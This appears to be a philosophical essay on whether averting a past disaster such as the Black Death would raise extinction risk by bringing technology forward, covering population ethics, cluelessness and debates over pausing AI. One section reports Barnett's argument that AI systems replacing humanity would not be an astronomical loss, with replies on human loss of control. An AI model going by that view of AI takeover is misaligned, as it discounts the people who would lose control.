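In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a complete pause, partly because he feared that authoritarian states would build the technology first. He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable system to help improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project that a year or two wouldn't be nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an agreement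 with China. By his group's very uncertain estimate, the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

A plague in 1350 that set technology back by six years would have delayed AI 36 times as long as a two-month pause by AI companies. But the pause could be worth more, because safety researchers could keep working during it, while the plague would have held back safety research along with everything else.

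AI might also speed up safety work in a way that wasn't possible before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields such as mathematics, where people can make progress by reasoning or simulation alone. If safety work is mainly a long series of theoretical steps, as Yudkowsky thought, AI could shorten each one. But researchers would first need good reason to trust the AI helping them, and they might have to establish that at human speed. Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research in this way "nebulous".

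An earlier delay could still have helped if some safeguards improve with each generation, independently of technology. People might slowly become less cruel, for example, or better at settling disputes. Six years is only about a quarter of a generation, so the gain would be small. For the delay to help overall, that gain would also have to exceed any harm the plague did to trust and government.

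## Weighing the lives saved against the chance of survival

If averting a disaster makes humanity less likely to survive, then according to the fourth premise, the reduced chance of survival matters more than the lives saved. Whether it does depends mostly on how many future lives are at stake and whether they count as much as the lives in danger now.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that averting a disaster saves 50 million lives, and that extinction would prevent 8 billion later lives, about as many as there are people today. The expected loss is the rise in the risk of extinction multiplied by 8 billion. It cancels the gain when the rise is

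50 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.625%

or 0.625 percentage points. If a trillion later lives are at stake, a rise of 0.005 points is enough. But if averting the disaster lowers the risk by the same amount, it adds another 50 million expected lives and so doubles the gain.

| Effect of averting the disaster on extinction risk | Net lives, 8 billion at stake | Net lives, 1 trillion at stake |
|---|---|---|
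| Rises by 0.625 points | 0 | −6.2 billion |
| Rises by 0.005 points | +49.6 million | 0 |
| No change | +50 million | +50 million |
| Falls by 0.005 points | +50.4 million | +100 million |
| Falls by 0.625 points | +100 million | +6.3 billion |

In the right-hand column, a change of 0.625 points matters over 100 times as much as the 50 million lives. So for anyone who expects very many future lives, the answer can depend almost entirely on whether the risk rises or falls. If a rise and an equal fall are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the 50 million lives are left to weigh.

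Counting lives is crude, since the disaster's victims would have died eventually anyway. If each victim loses 30 years and each later life would last 70, the break-even figure for 8 billion lives drops from 0.625 percentage points to about 0.27. But some of the people saved will have children, and if that adds another 50 million lives, the original figure doubles to 1.25 percentage points. Both corrections matter much less than the choice between 8 billion and a trillion lives.

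### Astronomical waste

Some estimates of the future are far larger than a trillion lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delaying the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, a huge group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that 10<sup>10</sup> people could live around each. That makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time, so each century of delay loses about 10<sup>23</sup> lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If computers could simulate human minds, he puts the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

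This makes delay very bad on the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If averting a medieval plague brought all later technology forward by six years, it would add 6% of a century's lives, or 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The people saved from the plague would be a negligible part of the benefit. The total view may therefore seem to imply that we should try to speed up technology above all else.

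Bostrom thinks safety should come first. Galaxies last for billions of years, while what people do now is likely to change when they are settled by only years or decades. Losing a 1% chance of a billion good years is as bad as losing ten million years for certain, so he reckons that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic, increasing the risk by six in a billion would cancel the benefit of arriving six years sooner.

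His estimate of the loss from delay also assumes that humanity's end will come from an outside cause, such as the stars burning out. If humanity's own development brings about the end, advancing sooner adds no extra years.

The total view has consequences that many people won't accept. With 10<sup>23</sup> lives at stake, it would be worth letting 50 million people die to lower the risk of extinction by one part in two thousand trillion. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, say that this kind of argument "overshoots", because it is meant to show that governments should do more to prevent catastrophes, but it also implies that they should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. They add that many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed.

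### Whose lives count

The average view ranks histories by how good the average life is. On this view, extinction is a loss only if later lives would have been better than those so far. Suppose that lives so far have been worth 1 each, later lives would be worth 2 each, and humanity would otherwise almost certainly survive. Each later life then counts for 2 on the total view but only for the additional 1 on the average view, so the rise in risk needed to cancel the lives saved is twice as large on the average view. If later lives would also be worth 1, extinction wouldn't change the average, and no rise in risk could cancel the lives saved.

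The average view can also favour a plague for reasons unrelated to extinction. Suppose a generation has 100 people whose full lives would be worth 1 each, and a plague kills 40 of them halfway through their lives. The next four generations have only 60 people each, but higher wages make their lives worth 1.1 each. The average over all five generations is about 1.01, compared with 1 without the plague, but the total is 344 instead of 500. Many people will take this as a reason to reject the average view.

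Person-affecting views consider how an act affects particular people. In the version Bostrom discusses, extinction is bad because it cuts short or otherwise worsens actual lives, and preventing happy people from ever existing isn't a further loss. He also points out that almost any act with large effects on the future changes which people are born, because different sperm fertilise different eggs. Such an act can't make the people born as a result better or worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed.

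This makes the Black Death a simple case. Without the plague, different couples would have met and had children at different times, so within a few generations nearly everyone born would have been a different person. Averting it would have saved people alive in 1347, and a rise in extinction risk six centuries later would have harmed none of them. Averting a disaster today is different, because the people saved could still be alive when a dangerous technology arrives.

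| View | Averting the Black Death | Averting a disaster today |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Worse if it raised extinction risk even very slightly | The same |
| Average | Depends on wages after the plague and on how good later lives are | The same, but recent disasters may not raise survivors' incomes |
| Person-affecting | Better | Better unless it raises the risk to people now alive by about 0.6 points |

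The last figure is based on assuming that 50 million lives are saved, that extinction would kill 8 billion living people, and that each death means the same number of years of life lost.

### An essay for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Effective Altruism Forum, 26 January 2026), Matthew Barnett argues against using astronomical numbers to justify delaying AI. He begins with the difficulty of prediction. Experts on housing policy disagree about its effects over 20 or 30 years, despite having plenty of data. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks decisions about AI should likewise rest mainly on effects that people can foresee.

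He then argues that replacement by AI isn't the loss Bostrom described. An asteroid could leave Earth without intelligent life, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps settle other stars. Barnett agrees that this would be an absolute disaster for the 8 billion people now alive, but he doesn't think it would carry the moral weight of losing 10<sup>23</sup> future lives.

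He believes advanced AI could greatly speed up medicine, and estimates that delaying it by ten years would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people it might have saved. He would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one point.

The break-even method shows where Barnett differs from people who want more delay. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is roughly 620 million in ten years, somewhat below Barnett's figure. Even if AI could have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 7.8 percentage points with 8 billion lives at stake, or by only 0.06 points with a trillion. A one-point cut would therefore be more than enough with a trillion lives at stake, but far too little with 8 billion. The case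 for delay thus depends largely on whether Barnett is right to leave out the distant future.

Several readers thought he wasn't. Denkenberger replied that the replacement argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, since even a difference of one part in a billion would involve astronomical stakes. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone humanity's loss of control, in which case the benefit would be some extra time on Earth. Denkenberger agreed that humanity would probably lose control eventually, but he didn't think this was certain. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting human control would be worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives in expectation, over 10,000 times the present population, if that control made the difference between 10<sup>23</sup> good lives and none.

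Another reader, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI could keep itself running. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too. This reply is especially relevant to averting a past disaster, because averting it might bring forward dangers such as engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, which leave no successor civilisation.

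Charlie Guthmann objected to the claims about both prediction and medicine. He argued that an observer five million years ago might have guessed that humans would become dominant and that chimpanzee numbers would fall, even though nobody could have predicted the details. He also thought Barnett couldn't claim not to know the harms of AI while taking its benefits for granted. He estimated that new drugs take at least seven years to win approval, so even very capable AI in 2030 might not help patients much until the early 2040s.

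Barnett also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found. The commenter titotal partly agreed, but thought this was a reason not to go faster, since people find it harder to adapt to rapid change. Learning from accidents also can't protect people against a first failure that kills everyone.

Barnett's essay doesn't discuss historical disasters, but its reasoning supports averting them, because the deaths from a plague are certain and near, while the supposed harm from earlier technology is distant and speculative. For the same reason, someone who agreed with him would also give little weight to a supposed fall in extinction risk.

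### What delay costs people now alive

In 2003 Bostrom noted that a person-affecting utilitarian would care more about speed, because people now alive must survive long enough to benefit from new technology. His 2026 paper develops this idea for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people in intellectual work. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

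He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence succeeded and medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of death for everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such risks, because this model leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

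In his next model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while safety research lowers the risk that the launch will kill everyone. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19%. At that point, another year of research would save no more people than would die during the wait. If the risk starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch immediately.

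Other assumptions change the best delay. In the case that starts at 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

- 11.3 years, if people value each later year 3% less than the year before
- 6.7 years, if life after a successful launch is also twice as good
- 8.4 years, if each additional year of life is also worth less to someone who already expects many

Like Amodei, Bostrom expects extra time to be most useful once researchers have capable systems to study. He therefore often finds that people should build such systems quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using them widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further, because the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

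We can also use his basic formula to calculate how a disaster today would affect the survivors' remaining life expectancy if it delayed superintelligence by six years. The figures below are in years.

| Risk of a launch now | Launch now | Six-year delay, risk falls 10% a year | Six-year delay, no safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,179 | 1,150 |
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,082 | 970 |
| 50% | 700 | 890 | 608 |

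The delay helps in only one of the six cases, when the risk is high and safety research continues at full pace. In that case, the disaster could raise average life expectancy even after counting 50 million deaths, because those are only about 0.6% of today's population. So even someone who cares only about people now alive could accept the fourth premise. But a disaster large enough to delay superintelligence by six years would probably disrupt safety research too.

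Bostrom deliberately leaves the value of future generations out of his paper and says that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy. He shows that people should wait longer for superintelligence if medicine greatly reduces deaths without it, but gives no probability of that happening. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

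In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also concluded that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to take greater risks. Making AI safer might therefore tempt them to launch it sooner, which could partly offset the benefit.

### Could it be right to let a disaster happen?

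Someone who accepted all four premises might still think it wrong to stand by while 50 million people died. Most people believe in a duty of rescue, meaning that someone who can save a life with little sacrifice ought to do it. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond shouldn't first estimate how the child's descendants will affect weapons research.

The duty has limits, however. The crew of a full lifeboat may have to leave a swimmer in the water if taking one more person aboard would sink it. Anyone who would let a disaster happen for the sake of humanity's survival has to claim that the world is like that lifeboat. But the crew can see that the boat is about to sink and has no other way to save the swimmer. The people saved from a plague would endanger humanity only if many others, perhaps centuries later, invented dangerous things and then handled them badly, and those others could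 choose differently.

Many people also think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. On this view, releasing a plague to gain time would be much harder to justify than failing to stop one. But the distinction doesn't excuse every failure to act. A government that keeps an effective vaccine from its citizens breaks its duty to protect them, and one that stops doctors from giving it is actively preventing a rescue. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter can't rely on the distinction. On their view, a gain in safety large enough to justify letting 50 million people die would also justify killing them, as long as the other effects were the same. Many people see this as a good reason to think that something besides the total matters.

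A defender of the argument could reply that rescuing people from the disaster also causes harm, because it exposes everyone later to more danger. This reply is weaker than it looks, because the rescuer intends no harm and other people's decisions would be the immediate cause of any catastrophe. If the rescue also changes who is born, it is hard to name anyone it has made worse off.

People who are unsure which moral view is right could weight each view by how likely they think it is. If someone gives a 10% chance to the total view, with a trillion lives at stake, and a 90% chance to a view on which only the 50 million count, the break-even rise in risk is 0.05 percentage points, ten times as high as on the total view alone. But this method lets the view with the largest numbers dominate. With 10<sup>23</sup> lives at stake, the total view would decide almost every case even if it had only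 a 10% chance of being right.

Another method is to imagine a parliament where each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Delegates for the views that favour rescue would hold a majority here, so they could insist on averting the disaster. In return, they might agree to spend more on protecting future generations. This seems a more sensible compromise, because the two aims rarely conflict so directly in practice.

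Shulman and Thornley propose something similar for governments. They use Ord's risk estimates to calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next ten years. They argue that this justifies far more spending on prevention, even if future generations don't matter at all. The money could pay for better protective equipment, safer laboratories and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. People who care more about the distant future could then persuade others to fund additional measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

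These measures may also be a far easier way to offset any danger from a rescue. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 3% over the next century. Suppose that averting a disaster raises existential risk by 0.005 percentage points, enough to cancel the benefit of saving 50 million lives if a trillion lives are at stake. Reducing the pandemic risk by 1/600 of its current level would offset that increase.

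If people also need more time, they can slow the dangerous technology directly, though this has its own risks. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause on AI could drive the work underground or into the military, or leave behind a powerful system of state control. He is less worried about a leading company using its lead to take more care, since that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. Any of these measures might fail, but to justify letting a disaster happen, someone would have to show that they were all worse than 50 million deaths.

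## Whether the effects of changing history can be judged

People deciding whether to avert a disaster need some idea of what each choice would lead to. Barnett doubts that anyone can foresee the effects of a policy even 30 years ahead, and averting the Black Death would have had more than six centuries of effects by now. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that this kind of ignorance is a serious problem for any theory that judges acts only by their consequences.

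In his example, a bandit raids a village in what is now southern Germany, about a century before the birth of Jesus. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her may have had worse consequences than all his crimes. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, tells a similar story that may be true. A German priest reported that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had saved Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys.

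Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply Lenman's argument to Hitler himself. The Holocaust changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist seems unable to tell whether starting it was wrong. But it was obviously wrong, which suggests that consequentialism is false. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that a theory about what matters could be true even if people can't reliably work out what it requires. It also denies that unknown effects prevent people from comparing the expected value of their options.

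### Effects that cancel out and effects that don't

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why the effects of an act are unlikely to fade with time, as some philosophers have hoped they would. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay is enough to change which child they conceive. A different child will live a different life and have different descendants.

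The good and bad effects probably won't balance either. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. With a million effects, the average distance will be about 800 units. If helping the old woman is worth one unit, the chance that it improves the world overall is barely more than 50%.

Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness shouldn't affect anyone's decisions. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. If both are equally likely, they cancel out in expected value, and the choice depends on the benefit to the woman.

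Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If someone is about to take a book from an unfamiliar shelf, the chance that its cover is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle can't hold in general, but thinks some restricted version must be right, because otherwise nobody could say that an unfamiliar coin is as likely to land heads as tails.

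She is more worried about "complex" cluelessness, which arises when people have some reasons to think one option's long-run effects would be much better, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving away malaria nets, which saves children and so affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments rely on different evidence, so they don't cancel out as the two stories about a dictator do. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

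### Where a prevented plague fits

Averting the Black Death would have involved both kinds of cluelessness. It might have saved an ancestor of a tyrant or an ancestor of the person who would have stopped him. Nobody has any reason to expect one more than the other, so these possibilities don't count for or against averting the plague.

The effect on technology is a case of complex cluelessness. There are serious reasons both for and against thinking that the plague delayed invention, and likewise for thinking that technology is more dangerous if it arrives earlier.

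Combining two such uncertain steps gives a conclusion hardly more reliable than a coin toss. Suppose someone is 60% confident that averting the plague would have brought technology forward, and 60% confident that earlier technology makes survival less likely. Averting the plague lowers the chance of survival if both beliefs are true (36%) or if the opposite of both is true (16%), which gives a total of 52%.

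Even so, the difference between 48% and 52% can decide whether averting a disaster is better on balance. In the table, averting the disaster saves 50 million lives and either raises or lowers the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, with a trillion later lives at stake.

| Chance that averting the disaster raises the risk | Expected change in later lives | Net effect, including the 50 million saved |
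|---|---|---|
| 48% | +80 million | +130 million |
| 50% | 0 | +50 million |
| 52% | −80 million | −30 million |

The net effect becomes negative if the probability of a rise in risk exceeds 51.25%, and nobody can estimate the consequences of a medieval plague that precisely. Showing that the effect on risk is too small to matter would avoid this problem. If the effect were only 0.002 percentage points, even a guaranteed rise would mean an expected loss of just 20 million lives. But this doesn't help people who think that vastly more than a trillion lives are at stake.

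### Mogensen's stronger claim

Mogensen thinks that when the evidence is this poor, a reasonable person may keep a range of probabilities instead of choosing one. He defends the "maximality rule" as a plausible way to decide. Under this rule, someone should prefer one option to another only if it has a higher expected value for every probability in the range. With a range of 48% to 52% in the table, the rule permits either averting the disaster or letting it happen.

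Mogensen compares a charity that provides malaria nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, while the average wish costs $7,500. But saving children may also affect population and innovation, and therefore the risk of extinction. Mogensen points out that if the future could be large enough, a change in that risk of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might matter more than the lives saved. So someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the nets, though he doesn't claim that the wishes are better. He admits that he can't prove the range of reasonable probabilities must be wide enough to support this conclusion, and that his argument rests "in large part on an appeal to intuition".

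A sceptic could reply, as Greaves suggests, that people should settle on their best single estimate and act on it. If that estimate is exactly 50%, the 50 million lives decide the matter. Greaves isn't sure the sceptic is right, but she notices that everyday choices have the same structure. People choose jobs and decide whether to have children with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most aren't paralysed by this, so perhaps donors and governments shouldn't be either.

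The maximality rule can also give strange results, as Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow could be anything from 10% to 90%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. Another pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probability in the range, so the rule allows someone to refuse first one and then the other.

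This is a reason to judge policies together. At some probabilities in the table, averting the disaster is no better than doing nothing. If a government also spends enough on safety to cut extinction risk by 0.005 points, the combination gains at least 20 million lives even at a probability of 52%. The rule then requires the government to prefer the combination to doing nothing, but it still permits spending on safety while letting the disaster happen. If consequences leave both options open, other moral reasons can decide between them, and the duty to rescue people in danger clearly favours averting the disaster.

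### A past with different people in it

Changing the past would also change who exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined the moral difficulty this creates, the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives the child a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Her actual child can't complain that he would have been better off if she had waited, because he wouldn't have existed. Yet most people think she had a good reason to wait.

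Almost certainly, nobody alive today would have existed without the Black Death. Suppose that one different child was born in 1350, and that the child and every descendant had two children. After 26 generations, or about 650 years, the latest generation would number 67 million if no descendants had married each other. The true number would be smaller because distant cousins marry, but small changes in when people meet and conceive would alter many other births too, and the Black Death affected far more than one birth.

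The Black Death, then, has neither harmed nor benefited anyone now alive, in the ordinary sense of leaving them worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Some philosophers think that being brought into existence can itself be a benefit. On that view, people with good lives have benefited from the plague, but also from every other event that led to their conception, including trivial ones such as a shower of rain.

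Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have worse lives than those who would have existed instead. This explains why the girl should wait to have a child. But it can't settle whether averting the Black Death would have been better, because that would have changed the number of people as well as their identities. Parfit looked for a principle that would also cover such cases, but didn't find one that satisfied him.

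If a laboratory in a plague-free world carelessly released a deadly virus, it would harm people who already existed. Those people could blame the laboratory, but they couldn't say that whoever stopped the plague had made them worse off.

### Only survivors can look back

Everyone who studies the past lives in a history that humanity survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave nobody to study them.

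In one example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption in a given million years, and people survive an eruption in five more. People can therefore examine the rocks in 55 worlds, but they find an eruption in only five of them, or one in 11. The true risk is 5.5 times as high as that rate. By this reasoning, our survival is weak evidence that our path was safe.

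Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disagrees. He imagines a Martian who could have watched life on Earth end but instead saw it survive for a very long time. She would conclude that the risk was probably low. Someone on Earth with the same information should reach the same conclusion, even though they couldn't have observed their own extinction.

Suppose geologists find one eruption in ten periods of a million years and want to know whether the chance per period is 10% or 50%. If they consider only histories in which people survived, this record is about four times as likely at 50% as at 10%, which is the effect that concerns Ćirković and colleagues. But people are about 154 times as likely to survive all ten periods if the chance is 10%. Together, these two facts favour 10% by about 40 to one.

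Thomas seems to be right about this example, but our survival of the nuclear age is weak evidence that it was safe, because the record is short. If the yearly risk of extinction has been 0.1% since the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, humanity had a 93% chance of surviving until 2026. At 1% a year the chance was 46%, and at 5% it was 2%. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by only two to one.

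### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the time traveller

In an online discussion about using time travel to prevent existential catastrophes, one participant advised against changing a past that humanity had survived. Even making the Cuban Missile Crisis less dangerous would have unpredictable side effects, and perhaps both sides needed the shock to become more careful.

This is good advice for a time traveller. We know that humanity survived from 1949 to 2026. Changing history would mean going through those years again with different luck, and at an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction over that period would be 7.4%. With 8 billion later lives at stake, the expected loss is nearly 600 million lives. A time traveller who went back to save 50 million people from a plague would therefore also need to make the present or future much safer.

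But this is no reason to think the plague was useful. The same advice would apply to someone who wanted to cause an additional plague, or to move a single stone in 1300, because either might lead to a different twentieth century. The advice also relies on hindsight, since people in 1348 couldn't know that their descendants would survive the nuclear age. For them, that risk lay ahead whether or not they averted the plague. Similarly, someone who has survived a round of Russian roulette shouldn't replay it, but their survival doesn't show that it was sensible to play.

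The Cuban missile crisis may have made leaders more careful. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link between their leaders, and together with Britain they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. Suppose, generously, that the crisis reduced the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5% for the next 30 years. The chance of avoiding war in those years would rise from 74% to 86%. The crisis would then have improved the overall chance of avoiding war only if its own chance of starting one was below about 14%. President Kennedy reportedly put that chance at between one in three and even. If he was right, averting the crisis would have been better, even though it ended peacefully.

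### If a plague was useful, what about everything before it?

Anyone who thinks the Black Death was useful because it delayed technology has to consider earlier misfortunes too. A satirical essay takes this reasoning as far back as the evolution of the human hand. It starts with the worry that AI safety research has mostly helped people build more capable AI. Its candidates for the original mistake include the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and the ancient Greeks' failure to discover evolution.

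The essay then considers animals that lacked our advantages, such as crows, which have no hands, and octopuses, which can't light fires underwater. Such species might have needed more intelligence than humans did to develop technology, so they might have been better at making AI safe by the time they built it. The essay concludes that human evolution was bad for human values, and that we should prefer to go extinct and let a cleverer species replace us.

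Many readers will think that an argument with this conclusion must be wrong, but the conclusion's absurdity doesn't show which premise is false. The essay also relies on more than delay, because its imaginary species are safer due to being more intelligent when they reach each level of technology. A plague that sets back science, government and weapons by six years doesn't make people any wiser when they build the weapons.

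Someone who thinks that plagues help by giving people more time to develop safeguards could try to limit the argument by saying that each additional delay helps less, or that too many disasters would damage the institutions that develop the safeguards. Without some such limit, they would also have to welcome famines and infant deaths throughout prehistory.

The same reasoning would count against farming and writing as well as clean water. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that all three did more harm than good can't consistently give more than 5% to a set of premises that implies they did. This is a strong objection to the general claim that anything that speeds up technology is harmful. It doesn't refute narrower claims, such as that the Second World War made nuclear weapons arrive too soon, because these imply nothing about farming or writing.

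### Which changes last?

A change in 1350 can affect how people handle dangerous technology today only if some of its effects last that long. According to one forum post on lasting social change, an event changes humanity's long-term path only if its effects are extremely long-lasting, are morally important, and would not have happened anyway a little later.

Before 1800, gains in income rarely met the first condition because population growth tended to use them up. Some customs and beliefs lasted much longer. In India, members of many castes have married almost entirely within their own group for thousands of years. The geneticist David Reich reports that groups living side by side in the same village typically differ genetically two to three times as much as northern and southern Europeans do. The caste system may not have been inevitable. Related peoples seem to have brought weaker systems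 of hereditary classes to ancient Persia, Greece and Rome, but nothing comparable to caste survived there.

Religious rules can last too. Muslim countries still drink much less alcohol than most others, and a different set of countries might do so if Muslim armies had won the Battle of Tours in 732 or lost the Battle of Talas in 751. But even an established custom can change quickly. According to the historian Fabian Drixler, perhaps a third of lives in eighteenth-century eastern Japan ended in infanticide, although one reviewer thought abortion explained the missing births. Local governments began to monitor pregnancies and pay poor parents to raise their children. By 1850 a typical couple was raising four or five children.

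These examples have a selection effect of their own. Caste and the ban on alcohol are easy to notice because they survived, while people have forgotten countless customs that died out. The surviving customs therefore can't show how likely it is that a custom begun after a plague would last. Shulman may still be right to expect most cultural changes to fade.

Still, a plague's most lasting effects might be on law, religion or family life rather than on the number of inventors. The end of serfdom in England may be an example. Such effects are especially hard to judge in advance. Someone who watched the caste system begin might have guessed that it would cause much misery, but could hardly have known whether it would make nuclear weapons easier or harder to control.
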